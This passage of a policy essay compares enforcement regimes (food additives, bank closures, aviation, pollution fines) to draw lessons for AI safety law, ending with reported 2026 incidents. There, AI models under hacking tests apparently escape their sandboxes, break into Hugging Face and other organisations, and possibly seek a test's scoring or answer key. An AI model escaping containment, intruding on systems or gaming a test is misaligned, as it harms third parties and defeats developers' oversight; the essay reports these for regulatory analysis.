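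When the FDA revoked the approval in January 2025, it found that the dye was safe by the ordinary standard. According to the order in the Federal Register (2025), the dye causes thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal process specific to rats. Tests on female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs found no cancer. The FDA estimated the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while male rats showed no harmful effect at 35.8 milligrams. It put the safety margin at 210-fold, although those two figures give about 143-fold.

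None of this allowed FDA to keep the dye authorized, because the clause applies to cancer in any animal. FDA (2025) told the public that scientific evidence did not support claims that the dye endangers people. The agency also refused an exemption for Micro-Tracers, a company that uses the dye to check whether medicated animal feed is evenly mixed. The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations* reports that this refusal lifted an automatic stay and confirmed the deadlines. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug manufacturers have until 18 January 2028.

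Manufacturers may still go to court. The legal commentator Shaheen suggests that they could argue for a minimal-risk exception using *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law. This argument seems unlikely to work. In *Public Citizen* the FDA itself argued for leniency, and the judges refused to defer to it because they thought the law was clear.

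The Delaney clause's biggest defect was that it made a tumour in a laboratory animal grounds for a ban. This was reasonable in 1958, when nobody could estimate a safe dose. Toxicologists later learned to do so, but the clause was too rigid to let officials use the better evidence. An AI law that banned any model that ever produced a dangerous answer in testing, however contrived the prompt, could go wrong in the same way.

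### Closing banks on time

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors when a bank fails, so it loses money if the regulator waits to act until the capital is gone.

Regulators waited far too long to close insolvent lenders during the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loans were small lenders that mostly financed houses. Many became insolvent when interest rates rose, because they had to pay savers more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. Regulators responded by lowering capital requirements and allowing accounting that made the lenders' finances look better. The owners had little of their own money left to lose, so they had a strong incentive to gamble with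 insured deposits, much like the "judgment proof" company in Shavell's model.

The best-known case was Lincoln Savings, owned by Charles Keating. Examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing it in 1987. Keating enlisted five senators to speak to the regulators, who then moved Lincoln's supervision to Washington and let it operate until April 1989. Its failure cost the government around $3 billion. More than 1,000 savings and loans failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion.

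Congress concluded that regulators would keep postponing bank closures if they had a choice, so in 1991 it passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action", which forces them to take stronger steps as a bank's capital falls. The table shows two of the main capital ratios in their current form. The risk-based ratio gives safer assets less weight, while the leverage ratio weights all assets equally.

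| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a recovery plan, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must order stronger action, such as raising capital, merging or replacing managers |
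| Critically undercapitalised | – | Tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, at or below 2% of assets | Regulator must normally close the bank |

An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a recovery plan, and the regulator normally has 60 days to accept or reject it. When a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, which takes control away from its owners. The regulator may try something else only if it records its reasons and the FDIC agrees, and it must reconsider every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised about a year later, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets strict conditions, which include senior officials certifying that it is viable.

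This is graded enforcement with a mandatory response at each level. Like the limits that shut down a reactor, it leaves a margin. Congress set the closure point at 2% rather than zero so that the FDIC could sell a failing bank while it still had some capital left. The law also requires an inspector general to investigate any failure that causes the insurance fund a large loss, which makes it harder for a regulator to ignore the rule quietly.

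### When the trigger comes too late

The rule had its first severe test after 2008. Nearly 500 banks failed by the end of 2013, costing the insurance fund more than $70 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in 2011 and found that every bank that failed after going through the process for low capital caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

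That comparison overstates the rule's failure because it leaves out banks that recovered or raised capital early to avoid the rule. Regulators told GAO that the process encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But GAO also found that capital is a lagging indicator. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear first, and by the time capital falls below the threshold, a bank may be beyond rescue. The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion the same year.

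Suppose a bank reports $10 billion in assets and $600 million in capital. Its leverage ratio is 6%, so it is well capitalised on this measure. But if it has $500 million in unrecorded loan losses, its real capital is $100 million against $9.5 billion in assets, or about 1.1%. A reported ratio that low would require the regulator to prepare to close the bank, but the rule requires nothing until the loss appears in the accounts.

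A fixed threshold also gives a bank a reason to delay recording its losses, and officials sometimes help. In May 2008 a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, count $18 million in new capital as though it had arrived by the end of March. Without the money, IndyMac would have fallen just below the 10% line for a well-capitalised bank. It failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

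Silicon Valley Bank was still classed as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023. At the end of 2022, its long-term bonds were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, and its total equity was about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed the higher value because the bank said it would hold the bonds until they matured. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and regulators closed the bank the next morning, too quickly for any deadline measured in weeks to have helped.

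Officials could always act before the capital thresholds required them to. GAO found in 2011 that they often spotted the early signs of trouble but did not consistently respond in time, and it criticised the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank on similar grounds. In 2024 it urged Congress to consider mandatory triggers based on something other than capital. So the banking rule failed mostly because its triggers were based on capital, and the evidence gives little reason to think more discretion would have worked better.

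An AI law would face the equivalent danger if it based a shutdown trigger on a figure that the developer calculates itself and that changes only after the risk has grown. An earlier trigger, however, relies on a measure further from actual failure, so it will more often shut down a bank or a model that would have been fine.

### Correcting honest mistakes

In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a new approach to enforcement, now called its Compliance Program. It had concluded that fines and licence suspensions did little to prevent errors by people who were trying to follow the rules. If a breach results from a simple mistake, a flawed procedure, a misunderstanding or a loss of skill, inspectors can now respond with a "compliance action", such as retraining for the pilot or a change to the airline's procedure. The FAA doesn't treat a compliance action as a formal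 finding of a violation.

The rules remain as strict as before. A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude has still broken a rule, but will probably only need more training. A pilot who knowingly flies three hours after drinking can lose their licence, because the programme excludes intentional and reckless conduct. It also excludes people and companies that are unwilling or unable to correct the problem.

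An older scheme protects pilots and other aviation workers who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, they have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the safety lessons. If the FAA learns of a breach by other means, it may still find a violation, but it won't fine or suspend someone who reported the breach within ten days. The breach must have been inadvertent and the person's first in five years, and the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

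These conditions stop pilots from breaking a rule on purpose and then reporting it to escape punishment. Pilots can also trust NASA more readily than the FAA, because NASA has no power to punish anyone.

It is less clear whether correction without punishment works. GAO reported in 2020 that the FAA had started using more compliance actions and fewer penalties without evaluating whether this improved safety. No office was responsible for overseeing the whole programme. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had often accepted explanations from American Airlines that did not identify the underlying cause of a maintenance problem. Inspectors had also closed cases without making sure the correction worked.

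Both findings concern enforcement. Forgiving an honest error in exchange for a correction makes sense only if somebody checks the correction, and checking takes more work than collecting a fine. A regulator with few technical staff could easily end up forgiving errors on the basis of documents it hasn't verified.

The FAA has also stopped being lenient when it thought the behaviour called for punishment. As disruption on flights increased in January 2021, it stopped sending warnings to passengers who assaulted or threatened crew and began seeking fines of up to $37,000 per violation. Airlines reported nearly 6,000 unruly passengers that year and about 2,500 in 2022. The fines probably don't explain most of this fall, because more than two-thirds of the 2021 reports involved face masks and the mask requirement ended in April 2022.

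### Just culture in Europe

European law calls a similar idea "just culture". Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, staff should not be punished for actions in line with their training and experience, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts" remain punishable. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report specified safety events within 72 hours. Their employers may not penalise them for what they report, and governments must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learned of only through the report.

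The protection ends if someone showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional care. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor who learns of the event from another source may be able to bring charges.

In 2001, before the European Union did the same, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially without being punished. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. The increase is strong evidence that fear had kept controllers from reporting, but it doesn't prove that flights became safer, because the number of reports doesn't show how many errors people make.

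Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Radar and flight recorders give investigators an independent account of many events, so a pilot who stays silent may be caught anyway. Small errors are frequent, and regulators can learn from thousands of them before one causes a crash. A frontier developer's tests are recorded mainly on its own computers. An engineer there who noticed that a required test was missing could benefit from European-style protection, but the law would have to shield the engineer without excusing a company that deliberately skipped the test.

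## What does research on enforcement show?

The histories of nuclear, food, banking and aviation law show how particular rules turned out, but not what would have happened under different ones. Economists have tried to find out with field experiments and with statistical models fitted to years of enforcement records. Four of the five main studies concern pollution, and the other concerns drunk driving. They compare ways of setting penalties, using discretion or treating companies that report their own violations. None compares an absolute obligation with a qualified duty, or strict liability with a fault requirement.

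### Fines that rise with a company's record

The largest study, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), examines how the EPA and state agencies enforce the US Clean Air Act against plants with especially serious or repeated violations. Officials label such a plant a "high priority violator", then inspect it more often and fine it more heavily until it has fixed every outstanding problem. A Texas refinery entered this category in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When it had another small release in 2012, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. It left the category in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

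The data cover 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. Plants complied in about 96% of quarters. Ordinary violators invested in pollution control in 4.9% of quarters, and high priority violators in 17.5%. Blundell and colleagues used these choices to estimate how costly fines, inspections and investment are to plants, and then simulated other ways of setting fines. The figures below are averages per plant per quarter.

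| Fine policy | Plants in the high priority category | Fines | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| High priority fines doubled | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |
| Fines in proportion to damage, pollution unchanged | 14.7% | $1,580 | $1.53 million |
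| Fines equal to the full damage | 1.7% | $55,240 | $1.32 million |

If fines did not rise with repeated violations, regulators would have to accept 164% more pollution damage or collect about six times as much in fines. Escalation lets regulators keep most fines low because plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so after the first violation, while the rest wait until higher fines make the investment worthwhile.

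This study tests only one of the four choices, the penalty, and only one way of grading it. The "same fine" policy removed the increase for a bad record but still let fines vary with region, industry and the likely gravity of a violation. The fifth row is a problem for the view that a fine should match the harm. Actual fines are about 13 times higher for high-priority violators than for ordinary ones, although the high-priority violators' plants do only 1.7 times as much damage. Fines in strict proportion to damage would have to total almost five times the current amount to achieve the same pollution level. European courts allow fines to reflect past offences, so the law leaves some room for this kind of escalation.

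The 164% figure is imprecise, and its standard error implies that pollution damage under equal fines could plausibly range from $1.7 million to $6.4 million. The simulation also removed every other consequence of being a high priority violator, such as bad publicity, so the fines alone may matter less than the table suggests. Those other consequences could be large. EPA kept a monthly watch list of facilities, and some of the lists became public in late 2011. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) estimates that a plant's chance of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it was first listed.

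Escalating penalties more steeply is not always better. Doubling the fines for high-priority violators would cut pollution damage by only 3.3%. Shimshack and Ward (2019) call the treatment of frequent violators "an unsettled problem" for regulators with limited resources and costly sanctions.

### Harsher penalties past a fixed line

*Punishment and Deterrence* (Hansen, 2015) tested penalties that increase at a threshold. The data came from Washington state between 1999 and 2011, according to a University of Oregon press release (*Oregon study*, 2015). Driving there becomes an offence at a blood-alcohol level of 0.08, and the penalties are harsher from 0.15. Drivers measured at 0.079 and 0.081 have drunk almost the same amount, so if those at 0.081 reoffend less, the punishment is the likely reason.

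Drivers just over the first line were up to 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend, a fall of 17%. This implies about 12 in 100 drivers just below the line were caught again, compared with 10 in 100 just above it. Crossing the higher line reduced reoffending by another percentage point, or 9%.

The second result supports graded penalties, since extra punishment for a worse offence had an extra effect. It doesn't show that grading beats a flat penalty, because a flat penalty as harsh as the upper step might have worked as well. It also covers only drivers the police had already caught, so it doesn't measure how many others the threat of punishment deterred. In an earlier version of the paper, Hansen argued that lowering the limit to 0.05 would save relatively few lives, and that penalties that rose steadily with blood alcohol would do more to deter the drivers most likely to be in fatal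 crashes.

The 0.08 blood-alcohol limit resembles an absolute obligation, since a driver over it can't avoid conviction by showing that he drove well. But every driver in the study faced the same limit, so the results can't show whether a vaguer duty to drive sober would have worked less well.

Punishment may also work without deterring anyone. de Figueiredo (2016) found that sanctions for drunk driving reduced crashes and reoffending mainly by keeping offenders off the road (incapacitation). One law lengthened licence suspensions and encouraged devices that make a driver take an alcohol test. It reduced reoffending while the suspensions lasted, but the effect ended soon afterwards. By analogy, withdrawing an AI model would prevent harm from that model without necessarily making its developer more careful with the next one.

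A threshold can also distort behaviour. Heumann (2026) describes how American officials flagged organ-transplant centres whose patients' survival rates fell below a set level. A flagged centre faced a rigorous review and could lose its Medicare contract, which it might need to stay open. Results improved, especially at the worst centres, but some centres removed high-risk patients from their waiting lists. Banks under pressure to meet capital thresholds had a similar reason to delay recording losses. An AI developer facing shutdown after a certain number of failed tests could choose easier tests or stop looking for dangers that could count against it.

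### Discretion over inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran a field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group and had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of picking targets.

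Compliance rose only slightly with the extra inspections. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting, because the extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections that officials had chosen. When officials could choose, half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

The economists then used the experiment to model the regulator's choices. They estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

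This is good evidence for giving officials discretion over where to look for violations. It doesn't show whether they should also be free to excuse the violations they find. A law could let an AI regulator choose which developers to inspect and still require a fixed response to certain breaches.

### Discretion over fines

The best evidence on that second kind of discretion comes from *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021), which studies 228 California plants that treated household wastewater between 2000 and 2014. State law sets a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious discharge violation. The minimum also applies to lesser violations if a plant commits at least four within six months. Regional officials can impose higher penalties after considering matters such as the plant's conduct and ability to pay.

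The minimum penalty was mandatory on paper, but within four years officials had penalised only 42% of the eligible violations from 2000 to 2002. In 2005 and 2006, the state introduced a computer system to track violations and a central office to support enforcement. The share penalised within four years then roughly doubled, while the average penalty imposed stayed at about $3,200. The average number of these violations per plant fell from 1.39 to 1.10 a quarter.

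Kang and Silveira estimate that officials had previously acted as though imposing another dollar in fines cost them 86 cents in trouble and expense, and that this fell to about 20 cents afterwards. The pattern remained after the economists controlled for other changes, including those in the weather and some plants' equipment. A mandatory response written into an AI law will therefore probably fail if the regulator lacks the staff and systems to carry it out.

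They also simulated two limits on discretion. In the first, all plants faced the same schedule of penalties, which could still rise with the number of violations. In the simulation, average violations fell by about 6% and total penalties rose by about 1%, but violations increased at large plants, which officials punished more heavily when they had discretion.

Kang and Silveira also warn that a uniform schedule would increase violations at plants that posed a high threat to water quality, though their evidence for this is weaker. Such plants were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to violate more often, but the margin of error was larger than the effect once the economists allowed for all the uncertainty in their model.

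Officials also used their discretion as though a violation in a richer county did 47% more damage than one in a poorer county. Kang and Silveira interpret this as a response to local demand for clean water, but people in poorer counties could reasonably call it unequal protection.

In the second simulation, officials could set a different fine for each plant but had to use the same fine for every violation there. This is the closest any of the five studies comes to testing a flat penalty. To keep violations at their existing level, officials would have had to impose about 10% more in penalties, far below the 519% increase that Blundell and colleagues estimated for air pollution. The two simulations removed different kinds of escalation, one over a plant's history and the other within a single quarter. Even so, the gap between the estimates is a reason not to quote either as the general cost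 of flat fines.

Police discretion over speeding fines seems to have made roads less safe. Harsher fines reduced drivers' later offences and their risk of a crash, but officers tended to spare drivers who would have responded strongly to one. A regulator can make the same mistake by giving a friendly warning to a company that seems cooperative, when a large fine would have persuaded it to finish its tests next time.

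### Companies that report themselves

The EPA reduces or waives fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. It also found that regulators took a report as a sign of good self-policing and shifted inspections to other companies.

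The choices at issue here are how heavily to penalize companies and which ones to watch. Because the companies volunteered, those that came forward may already have been improving, and the policy itself may have changed little. Toffel and Short reported a more important limit in a 2008 version of the paper. Accidental releases of toxic pollution fell at facilities with clean records, but those with worse histories showed no sign of improvement. An AI regulator that relaxed its inspections after every self-report would therefore take the greatest risk with developers that had broken rules before.

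Companies also report their own breaches mostly when they expect to be caught. Facilities were more likely to do so if officials had recently inspected or prosecuted them. This fits the earlier argument that leniency can't replace a regulator's own ability to find breaches.

### Models and experiments on AI

Research on AI enforcement consists so far mainly of mathematical models and simulations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds reputation to Becker's condition for deterrence. A company complies if

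*k* < *ρ*(*F* + *L*)

where *k* is the cost of complying, *F* the fine, *L* the loss of reputation and *ρ* the chance that a breach both happens and leads to a penalty. The example uses the maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees under India's data-protection law, with invented figures of 100 million for compliance and 1 billion for reputation. The company then complies if *ρ* is above 2.9%, so the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than a higher fine.

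A field experiment in Fresno, California, supports this emphasis on detection, at least for small offences. In *Man vs. Machine* (2023), Browne, Gazze and colleagues randomly assigned households to different fines for breaking water-conservation rules, and to enforcement by smart meter or by inspectors. The meters raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and cut violations by 17%, while higher fines had little effect. The city cancelled automated enforcement after a surge in complaints.

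Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, reputation would matter far more than the fine. A developer that could save $50 million by skipping a test, and had a 50% chance of being caught and fined, would comply only if it expected the damage to its reputation from being caught to cost more than $99 million.

Two other models concern the duty itself. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) works out when a rule can keep unsafe providers off the market without excluding safe ones, given that a regulator sees only a limited sample of an AI model's behaviour. It assumes that providers calculate their expected profit rationally. According to the paper, a rule that passes this test can still fail if it defines the danger badly, and making providers prove compliance may favour large companies.

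*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts its model. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, with strict penalties for falling short. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no minimum at all. This could happen if the developer does less safety work because it expects the specialist to do more. So strict enforcement can't make up for placing a duty on the wrong company.

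Enforcement also depends on regulators' own incentives. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes a cost to the regulator of punishing unsafe developers, similar to the one Kang and Silveira measured in California. It also adds journalists and other commentators who can investigate developers or regulators.

The closest thing to a test of how a rule's wording affects compliance is *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which studied AI agents rather than companies. Twelve AI models received an environmental rule about large purchases and a list of suppliers, on which the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by 46 percentage points between the most and least obedient models. Some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low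 or the wording was not a command. These results are not evidence of how a developer's managers would respond to a law.

### From factories to frontier models

The pollution studies depend on large numbers of companies and violations. In the Clean Air Act data, regulators recorded a violation in about 0.55% of quarterly observations. Ten frontier developers with the same rate would together have about one recorded violation every four and a half years. AI breaches may well be more common, but a fine that rises with a company's past violations can do little until the company has some.

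AI policies are also hard to test because there are so few major releases. Suppose a regulator wanted to test whether harsher penalties reduced early releases from 12% to 10%, a drop about as large as the one Hansen found at the first alcohol threshold. A standard trial would need roughly 3,800 releases in each of two groups. If developers released 40 major models a year, the trial would take about 190 years. AI regulators will therefore have to rely for a long time on arguments about incentives and evidence from other industries.

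Escalating fines have the same weakness as responsive regulation, because the first violation may be the catastrophic one. In the Clean Air Act simulation, about 3.5% of plants were ordinary violators under the existing policy, compared with 1.6% when fines equalled the full damage from the start. Regulators could tolerate the extra minor violations because three more months of moderate pollution did limited harm and plants could fix the cause. The simulation measured average damage, but two policies with the same average can have very different chances of disaster.

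Wastewater regulators could measure violations far more easily than AI regulators can. California's wastewater plants had to sample their own discharges and compare them with numerical limits, and 95% of the violations recorded in the state's permit system came from companies' own reports. Inspectors visited 86% of the plants at least once a year, and employees who deliberately filed false reports risked prosecution. An AI law could adopt compulsory reports, inspections and personal liability, but it can't yet set numerical limits for most dangerous capabilities.

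These studies are also consistent with keeping duties absolute. The American air and water rules mostly set fixed pollution limits, and Washington set a fixed limit for alcohol, so the benefits of graded fines and targeted inspections appeared in systems whose duties were already strict. No study compared strict duties with duties to act reasonably, so the results don't support replacing a duty to test an AI model with a duty to test it reasonably.

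The findings apply best to the more ordinary parts of AI law, such as rules on recruitment software. Thousands of employers may use this software, and their missing records or late reports will probably be frequent, fairly easy to detect and possible to correct. A regulator could start with low fines, raise them for repeat offenders and measure the results within a few years. It could also assign some inspections at random, as Gujarat did, to check whether its officials were choosing the right employers to inspect.

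## How have suspected AI breaches been handled so far?

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under an AI safety law or publicly found that one had broken such a law. There is one disputed accusation in California and several inquiries into tests in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers. None has led to a public order or settlement. So far, they mostly show how officials use their discretion before anyone has proved a breach.

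### OpenAI's coding model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the new law. Nolan (2026) describes both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

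OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a high-risk model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI found no such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it has no definitive test and relies on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model.

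The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced a case since.

The dispute depends on what OpenAI's own document means and on an ability that nobody can yet measure well. The table assumes the safeguards were missing and compares SB 53's duty with a qualified one.

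| If it turns out that | Absolute duty to follow the framework | Duty to take reasonable care to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone requires the safeguards | Breach | Breach if OpenAI's reading was unreasonable |
| Autonomy is also necessary, and the model has it | Breach | Breach if OpenAI's tests were inadequate |
| Autonomy is also necessary, and the model lacks it | No breach | No breach |

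In the second row, OpenAI would have broken an absolute duty even if it had read the framework correctly and tested the model as well as anyone could. It might still have complied if the framework makes the safeguards depend on the company's test results rather than on what the model can actually do.

Under graded enforcement, the attorney general would have several reasons for restraint. OpenAI published its interpretation and completed its normal review, and nobody has publicly linked the missing safeguards to any harm. But it interpreted the ambiguous wording in its own favour just as it was releasing the model that posed its greatest cybersecurity risk yet. A small penalty, or a warning to fix the wording, would probably be proportionate.

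Under an absolute obligation, OpenAI could not use the ambiguity as an excuse if a court adopted the stricter reading. But the company could avoid the same breach next time by rewriting the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires little more than a voluntary plan that the company can change "as needed".

### The July 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. ECO's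 *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 AI agents were involved.

OpenAI had itself decided to pause another unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given the models access to the real internet. Other developers had similar incidents. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European, Australian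 and American websites among the targets of the incidents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had entered other organisations' systems. No authority has publicly said whether the companies broke the law.

### American authorities

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI in a letter that it "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They alleged that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated, despite seeing warning signs in earlier tests. They asked it to preserve 11 categories of records and to stop such tests until it could show it could run them responsibly. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers. California's attorney general did not sign the letter.

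The request to stop testing resembles a prohibition notice, but the attorneys general had no court order and took their facts from public reports. They wrote, for example, that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal an answer key. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The agents entered the system without permission either way, so their motive may not affect OpenAI's liability, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the letter as a finding of fact.

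The attorneys general relied on general laws. California's AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED explains that the law's duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Large developers must also send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Officials might learn from such an assessment that a test could go wrong, but they wouldn't necessarily learn that one had gone wrong.

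The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident also fell outside SB 53's enforcement rules. Under the current law, California apparently could not seek a penalty for a break-in at another company, though it could seek one over the disputed wording of a safety framework. Since the incident, OpenAI has asked for a stricter law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in cannot have prompted it. The FTC has not publicly accused Anthropic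 or OpenAI of a breach.

### From briefings to binding requests

The European Commission began by talking to the companies. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before going public. The officials were still deciding whether to follow up formally, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

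The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. A Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by then. A legal commentary on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which must be too late for at least some of them.

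Mondaq divides the requests into two groups. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal compliance talks.

At first the Commission would not name the recipients. In October, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told a group of news agencies that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe*. The two American developers had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a Euronews report that The Next Web had not independently verified.

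According to Virkkunen's account in ECO, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. KultureGeek reports that the office received the replies on 24 November, more than four months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It had not opened the formal proceedings that must come before a fine, although some news outlets had called the October requests an investigation, which they were in the everyday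 sense.

Virkkunen's comments also point to a weakness in the duty to report incidents. She said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Whether a reporting deadline runs from the attack or from its discovery therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If a law gave developers 72 hours from the end of an attack, the deadline would have passed on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. If the 72 hours began on discovery, OpenAI would have had until 23 July, but a company that monitored its tests poorly would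 gain extra time. A separate duty to monitor tests would reduce that advantage, as the duty to inspect equipment does for nuclear operators.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The Commission may struggle to show that the AI Act applied at all, because the Act has exemptions for research and development before a product goes on sale. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official conceded that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad interpretation to lead to the first legal battles with developers.

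Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Act could be enforced "starting from the testing phase" against a developer whose loss of control affects the European market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act. They warn that its rules don't cover research, testing or development, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

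On the official's reading, the outcome decides whether the law applies. If two developers ran the same badly isolated test and only one of the models got out, the Commission could act against that model's developer but not the other, even though both took the same risk. American nuclear regulators avoid this by penalising some near misses too.

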